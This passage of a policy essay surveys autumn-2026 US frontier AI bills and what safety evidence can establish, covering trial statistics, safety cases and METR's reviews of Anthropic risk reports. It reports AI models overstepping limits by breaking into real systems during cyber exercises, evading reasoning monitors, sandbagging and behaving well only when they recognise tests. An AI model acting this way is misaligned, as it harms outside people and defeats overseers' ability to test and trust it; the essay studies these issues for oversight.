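The government therefore carries the burden of proof, though not an especially heavy one. The Secretary appoints the hearing officer, and the courts cannot normally review a provisional order until a final one replaces it. The lack of accepted test methods would not prevent an order. The Secretary must apply any relevant methods the department has published, but a provisional order does not require a technical assessment.

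The bill's standard of proof matters less than its requirement that the government show evidence of danger. A lack of evidence that a model is safe is not enough. Boscombe Down could not verify the Chinook Mk2's engine software, but it also could not show that a crash was imminent. A regulator in the same position with an AI model would have no clear grounds for an emergency order under this bill. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

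### The proposals of autumn 2026

The July bill would also have stopped states from imposing their own duties on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. By December, none of the three serious frontier AI bills counted in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would override stronger state laws. The paper calls one of them, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

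The SAFE AI Act would go much further. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy, the only Republican of the three, as saying that developers "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

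This leaves the government to define adequacy as well as judge it. Most of the measures would start after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too slow given the pace of AI. Verification under the July FRONTIER Act could start at roughly the same time at the earliest. Almost from the beginning, the Secretary would have emergency powers to halt a model, so both bills let the government respond to visible danger well before anyone has to demonstrate safety.

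Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would require a company to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. It places the burden of proof on developers more clearly than any other proposal, because a developer that cannot make its case does not get a licence. Private verifiers would do the assessments, so a shortage of them could delay releases. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a shortage would instead delay the assessment requirement itself.

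Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different kind of rule, a duty of care, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Developers would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. A duty of care does not need an agreed evidence method on the day it begins, since a court can decide afterwards what a careful developer would have done, but a ruling after a catastrophe comes too late to prevent it. The negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests. Their draft is not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues listed in December.

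The AI developer Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The July FRONTIER Act also puts the burden on the government, but its orders take effect before they are argued. Under Anthropic's version, the model would stay available while the government made its case in court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Going through a court protects against an official who misuses the power to punish a disfavoured company, but the FRONTIER Act provides some of that protection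 through review of final orders. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, describes the company as on the defensive, and Anthropic has said it will revise the wording on state laws.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Meanwhile, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

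### Whether to wait for the tests

OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for listing obligations that form "a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Tests for severe risks, comparable reports and outside audits all depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. If Congress imposed the duties before those methods existed, companies would presumably use whatever methods they already had, and auditors would have nothing to compare them with.

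*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper, also puts standards first, proposing that federal agencies and national laboratories agree on a scale of hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, like the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Without a common scale, it argues, regulators cannot set requirements and examiners cannot enforce them. But it calls for the scale to be published within six months. Nuclear engineers and microbiologists based their categories on materials and organisms they could study. Whoever writes an AI scale in six months will have to guess at some of the boundaries, and these may be hard to move once companies have organised their work around them.

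The lack of tests is also an argument for legislating goals now. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* supports licensed private verifiers "because the tests don't exist yet". The best independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which depend on whatever access AI companies will grant. A legal duty would give them access and paying customers, and would draw money and talent into measurement. RATP's demand for proof had that effect on formal methods in Paris, but RATP could refuse to run the trains until it was satisfied, so its suppliers lost something as long as the evidence was missing.

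The July FRONTIER Act largely removes that pressure. The largest developers escape the duty as long as no verifier qualifies, so they benefit from the absence of the methods the bill is supposed to encourage. The European Code of Practice handles the same gap better on paper. A developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator must still decide whether the risk is acceptable and count the missing evaluation against itself, but the developer decides how much it counts.

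Some advocates of acting now care most about who writes the standards. In September a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders that the government, rather than AI companies, should set binding standards, that audits should be mandatory and independent, and that states should stay free to go further. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, made a similar point about the Great American AI Act, the draft that grew into the FRONTIER Act. He thought it was the best federal framework proposed so far, but worse than nothing as written because it would override so many state laws. If nobody knows which approach works, letting states try different ones has some value as an experiment, which a mistaken national rule would end everywhere at once.

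An advantage of disclosure is that regulators can require it before anyone knows what adequate safety looks like. They can require incident reports today, and a few years of reports would help people list how AI systems fail. Much depends on implementation, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

The coalition objects that transparency falls short without binding standards, and that lawmakers still cannot tell whether companies keep even their own commitments. An annual audit like the one in the FRONTIER Act would address the second objection without any new science, because an auditor can compare what a company promised with what it did. Disclosure cannot settle whether those promises were adequate. A developer could publish every test it ran, follow its framework exactly, and still comply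 fully with SB 53 when it released a model that nobody had shown to be safe.

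## What evidence about frontier AI can show today

A developer that wanted to go beyond SB 53 and show that its model is safe could argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would stop any attempt at harm, or that the model is disposed to behave well.

### Ability, safeguards and disposition

| Argument | Evidence it needs | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do the harmful thing | Hard tests, with serious effort to draw out what the model can do | Testers may have missed an ability, and the next model may have it |
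| Safeguards would block or catch the harm | Attacks by skilled testers, and counts of how often monitors notice planted misbehaviour | Attackers may try something the testers did not |
| The model could do harm but will not | Tests of behaviour, knowledge of how the developer trained the model, its record in use | Behaviour in tests may not match behaviour elsewhere |

A failed test shows only that the model did not manage the task with the tools and instructions it had. Someone else may get better results with different ones, or the model may have deliberately performed below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. An attacker can also keep trying, and a model that succeeds in one attempt in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

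Safeguards help most when they do not share the model's weaknesses. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may overlook the same things. The signallers on the Cambrian line had a similar problem because their screen depended on the program they were meant to check.

The third argument is needed once a model is capable of serious harm and might get past the safeguards. It is also the hardest to test, because it is a claim about what the model would do in situations nobody has tried.

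Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) combines all three arguments and concludes that there is a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive kinds.

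Four lines of evidence support the claim about severe misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic combines them to reach "very unlikely", which is reasonable if their errors are independent. Suppose each line would wrongly reassure Anthropic about one misaligned model in five. With independent errors, all four would do so for only one in 625. But if all four depend on watching how models behave in tests, and a misaligned model can recognise a test, the figure could be close to one in five. Butler and Finelli found the same weakness in systems that take a majority vote among three versions of a program. Anthropic's report acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more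 often than the company believes.

### What 1,000 clean trials establish

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks in which it could do something harmful, such as deleting a user's files to finish sooner, and it never does. By the formula given earlier, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the model does harm in less than 0.3% of such tasks. If users give the model a million of these tasks a day, it could still do harm in up to 3,000 of them.

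Three million clean trials would reduce the limit to one a day. A developer could run that many because it can copy a model freely, whereas aircraft makers could rarely afford to test more than ten flight computers at once. The number of trials is a much smaller obstacle for AI than it was for avionics. The main doubt is whether anyone can trust the test set-up, a concern Littlewood and Strigini raised in 2011 about long simulated runs.

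The bound holds only if the trials resemble real use. Let $u$ be the share of real tasks that are of a kind the tests left out. The overall rate of harmful acts is then

$$p = (1-u)\,p_{\text{tested}} + u\,p_{\text{untested}},$$

and the trials limit only $p_{\text{tested}}$. Suppose that 5% of real tasks involve a password the model was not supposed to find, and that it misuses the password in a fifth of them. Even if it never misbehaves otherwise, it does harm in 1% of all tasks, or 10,000 times a day. If the developer had drawn its 1,000 trials at random from real use, it would almost certainly have caught this. If it wrote the trials itself and did not think of passwords, a million more of them would not help.

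Two recent counts show how much the conditions matter. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had the model Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

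Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million records of Claude models in tests and training. The search found four cases in which a model had broken into somebody else's real system, or about one in 120 million records. But the first pass flagged only 9.2 million records for possible internet access, so in most of the others the model probably had no real system to attack. Both counts also cover different models and exercises. Neither gives the rate at which a model would misbehave in an ordinary office, and anyone quoting either count has to say what the model had the opportunity to do.

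Somebody also has to notice the harm. Anthropic's first search covered 141,000 records and found three of the four incidents. The fourth happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In the larger search, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged records, so a Claude model was checking the conduct of other Claude models.

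### When a model recognises a test

A person who knows that an inspector is watching may behave better than usual, and a model can do something similar. Suppose that it always behaves well when it recognises a test. Only the tests it does not recognise then say anything about how it behaves in use:

| Share of 1,000 tests recognised | Informative trials | 95% limit on the rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|---|
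| None | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 90% | 100 | 3% |
| 99% | 10 | 26% |
| All | 0 | No limit |

The developer usually does not know which row applies. A model sometimes writes in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and testers can count how often it does so. This count is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, because it may recognise one without writing that in its reasoning.

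The problem seems to be growing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model. OpenAI found that Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first finding weakens the evidence from behaviour tests, and the second weakens monitoring, one of the safeguards a developer could otherwise use when that evidence is weak. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was over how test recognition might have affected the alignment assessment.

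Mistaking a real situation for an exercise can also be dangerous, because a model may then do things it would otherwise avoid. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

A developer can weaken its own tests by using them during training. nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, raised this objection to the system card for Claude 4. If a company tests many versions during training, adjusts the training until most tests pass and then releases the result, the released model is bound to pass. Chance can produce part of this effect. A model that does harm in 0.3% of tasks has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without doing any, so if a company tests 20 such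 versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Adjusting the training adds to the problem because it can remove the bad behaviour from the tests without removing it elsewhere. A partial remedy is to keep some tests out of training, as the organisers of the Spadeadam explosions planned to do by withholding the results of one case from the modellers.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

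Computer-based tests can show that a model answers biology questions well, but a would-be weapon maker also has to succeed at hands-on lab work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a study from the summer of 2025 that randomly assigned 153 people to work in a real laboratory with either help from AI models or ordinary internet resources. Together, the tasks resembled the process of producing a virus from genetic material.

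Of the 77 people with AI help, 4 completed the core set of tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI, though this could also be chance. Taking the tasks together, the researchers estimated that AI help made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

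This is much better evidence than a written exam because it measures what people managed to do. The result makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not show that the models gave no help. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a large effect. Reliably detecting a doubling from 6.6% would take more than 300 people in each group. The trial also did not cover trained biologists, who might gain more from advice on the difficult steps.

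The result is out of date for current models. By October 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reported "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which measure how much AI helps people with such tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the statement, which gives no numbers. Amodei was defending the company's record and had a reason to stress the strength of its safeguards, but a developer usually gains little by describing its own product as dangerous.

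### Running out of hard tasks

To show that a model lacks an ability, testers need tasks that it fails. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and METR could not establish an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on mistakes it had seen the model make, such as misreading subtle instructions, and partly on the general trend and a little information from Anthropic. Butler and Finelli had shown the limits of extrapolating from a trend when nobody can measure the property in question directly.

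METR usually measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon of any model was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that METR could check, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried them. Harder tasks are expensive to produce because somebody has to write each one and people have to spend days attempting it to establish how hard it is.

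The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours. A rule that took effect at 40 hours would then be almost impossible to apply fairly.

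Models still do worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The best remaining evidence that models lack some ability therefore comes from tasks that people have to mark by opinion, so the results take longer to produce and are easier to dispute.

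### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity as the measure. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text, and it does not run out of questions as a test can.

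A language model reads a text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it gave probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually came next, its perplexity over $N$ pieces is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Unlike a score on a set of tasks, perplexity does not max out at 100%, and measuring it does not require hiring experts to attempt questions.

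Evidence about frontier AI can also reveal changes early. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its models predicted the company's own code, measured by loss, the logarithm of perplexity. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

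Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, usually after it has learned to predict text. This can make the model far better at writing software without making it better at predicting the next word. A company close to the limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and focus on reinforcement learning. It could also remove text from the training data that resembles the text used for the measurement.

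Kaplan's objections seem right for a binding limit. They matter less for an early warning, because companies have less to gain from cheating and a sudden change is informative even if the measure is incomplete. Neither company has shown how a given perplexity relates to a given danger, such as the ability to help with a weapon. European railways had a similar problem with Alstom's wheels. The old rule limited the wheel's shape, which was easy to check, when the real concern was whether the train swayed.

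Computing power, the measure used in current laws, has the same problem. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in SB 53.

### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the company's first attempt at such a risk assessment, put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic has asked outsiders to review its risk assessments since that first one. In its reviews, METR has repeatedly endorsed more of the conclusions than of the arguments for them.

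In its March 2026 review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage was very low, but it found several of the supporting claims weak and based its agreement partly on how the model had behaved in use. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Anthropic's February claim that the risk from AI taking over research and development was very low. METR did not think the Risk Report adequately supported that conclusion.

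Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the misalignment section of the August report in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited abilities, was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

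The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's reason for agreeing, that the model's abilities were limited, is also the one likely to stop holding first. The August report covers Claude Mythos 5, whose abilities METR had been unable to bound in June, so this judgement did not rest on a clear test result. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about tenfold in a year, and Anthropic will soon have to rely on its safeguards and its models' dispositions, which METR found less convincing.

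In November, METR had much better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The threshold was meant to mark the point at which models were speeding up research enough to need a closer look. Anthropic and METR, both well informed, could not settle whether the models had reached it.

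Readers outside the two organisations cannot settle it either. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, left out almost nothing important to its conclusions and noted the exceptions.

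Ajeya Cotra of METR argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outside investigators should produce new evidence rather than check companies' claims. Cotra writes that those claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Investigators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Open publication would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to companies. The obstacle is that the most informative evidence is sometimes a trade secret, as it was in METR's study.

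### Adapting safety cases to AI

A safety case should at least make clear which of these arguments a developer relies on. AISI made safety cases for AI a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies. Most published examples are sketches that argue from a particular kind of evidence, such as evidence that a model is not capable enough to help with a serious cyberattack.

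In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that work on AI safety cases has borrowed the name but little of the practice. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when development begins and revise it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model, largely on the grounds that the developer looked for problems and found none. They write that airliners are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, not because test aircraft didn't crash. Unless AI developers adopt these practices, the success of safety cases in other industries is no reason to expect them to work for AI.

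They recommend beginning with hazards and making decisions about them before and during training. A company worried about biological weapons might remove certain papers from the training data and record what it removed. It cannot easily produce that evidence after training, just as the buyers of the Mk3 Chinook could not easily get the source code after delivery. The company would also have to test the model for the removed knowledge, because the model might have worked it out from other sources.

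Feakins and colleagues also found mistakes in how cases are constructed. In one published case, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new cyberattacks rests directly on test results, with no argument connecting the two. That argument would have to explain, for example, why the system's failure at a particular set of hacking exercises rules out every new kind of attack. The claim looks much too strong once the argument is written out.

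Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for having bad "epistemic effects" and wants developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence throughout development, and that Greenblatt is describing "paper safety", in which writing the case becomes a formality. Their reply is fair in theory, but the Nimrod safety case was also paper safety, even though the people who wrote it worked in an industry with decades of practice.

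*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the person who approves a release understands the safety case. The paper points out that a good safety case used to be evidence that somebody had understood the system, because people could not write one otherwise. Now an AI model can produce a coherent case that nobody has thought through, and companies are under pressure to release quickly. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it cannot show that a person at Anthropic has understood the argument.

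Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the 2001 paper on SW01, and colleagues propose two additional documents. The first records why the argument deserves belief. It covers whether the argument is consistent, what facts support it, how it compares with outside knowledge, and which simplifications it uses. They use the term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is accurate enough for the decision. One example might be treating every test as independent.

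The second is a personal statement by the decision-maker, covering the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and the choice of how to frame the decision. The decision-maker must be able to explain, reason about, predict from, challenge and revise each of these, and must list what he or she does not understand about each. For example, an assessor might ask what would happen if the monitoring system were down for a day, which a manager who had only read the summary would struggle to answer.

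Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company that makes robots for shared workplaces and wants an AI agent to write their code. The agent might secretly pursue its own aims, and the plan was to withdraw it if anyone discovered this. Working through the case raised questions about timing, such as how long detection and response would take, and what would happen to code already in robots customers had bought. Those questions improved the case, which is some evidence that the method is useful. But the researchers played the roles themselves and have not yet tried the tests of understanding on real decision-makers.

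They also found that such a company would need a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could include in its own safety case. Frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases for their models.

### Objections to borrowing from older industries

The pace of AI development is the most obvious difficulty, because any evidence that takes a year to gather will describe a model that the developer has already replaced. The Protector aircraft took more than eleven years to get its certificate. At METR's rate of doubling, time horizons triple in six months, which is about how long it took to publish the laboratory trial with novices after it ended. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

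Companies choose when to release their models. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning in 2026 to improve safety after a series of incidents. A rule could make companies wait, as RATP did with its trains, although a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. Reusing evidence from an earlier model, as the European Code of Practice sometimes allows, would also save time, but it works best for minor updates, which are the least worrying releases.

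Open-ended use poses a different problem, because a safety case covers a stated use in a stated setting, while people use the same AI model to write poems, run servers and plan experiments. Safety engineers would answer that each use can have its own case. A hospital, for example, could make a case for using a model to summarise notes, with access to nothing else. Such limits help where somebody can enforce them, but they do little against a stranger who asks a public chatbot for help with a weapon. The developer therefore still needs a general argument about the worst things the model could do for anyone.

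AI also lacks the kind of theory older industries had. Statoil's engineers understood how droplets wear away compressor blades. The proofs on the Paris trains relied on existing mathematical logic, and the explosion modellers knew the physics of burning gas, even if they applied it badly. No comparable theory predicts from a network's training how it will behave in a new situation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that AI has no rigorous science of evaluation yet. It treats this as a reason for rules that generate evidence, such as reporting of harmful incidents, citing the history of consumer products and energy. Explosion research before Spadeadam shows that such rules can work. Operators had to make claims about blast walls, which gave them and HSE a reason to pay for the tests, but the sponsors of those tests knew what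 to measure.

The hardest objection to answer is that a model may behave differently because it is being tested. A gas cloud at Spadeadam burned as it would have burned on a platform, because being tested does not change how gas burns. None of the older methods in defence, rail or offshore energy was designed for equipment that might behave well only during the trial. Security engineers deal with opponents who adapt, and some have tried to write assurance cases for security, but Feakins and colleagues cite work that found practical difficulties in moving from safety to security. Testers can make their exercises more realistic, though a more capable model may detect smaller clues that it is being tested. Watching models in real use avoids much of the problem because the situation is no longer artificial, but, as with the Chinook Mk2, that evidence arrives only after people have been exposed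 to the risk.
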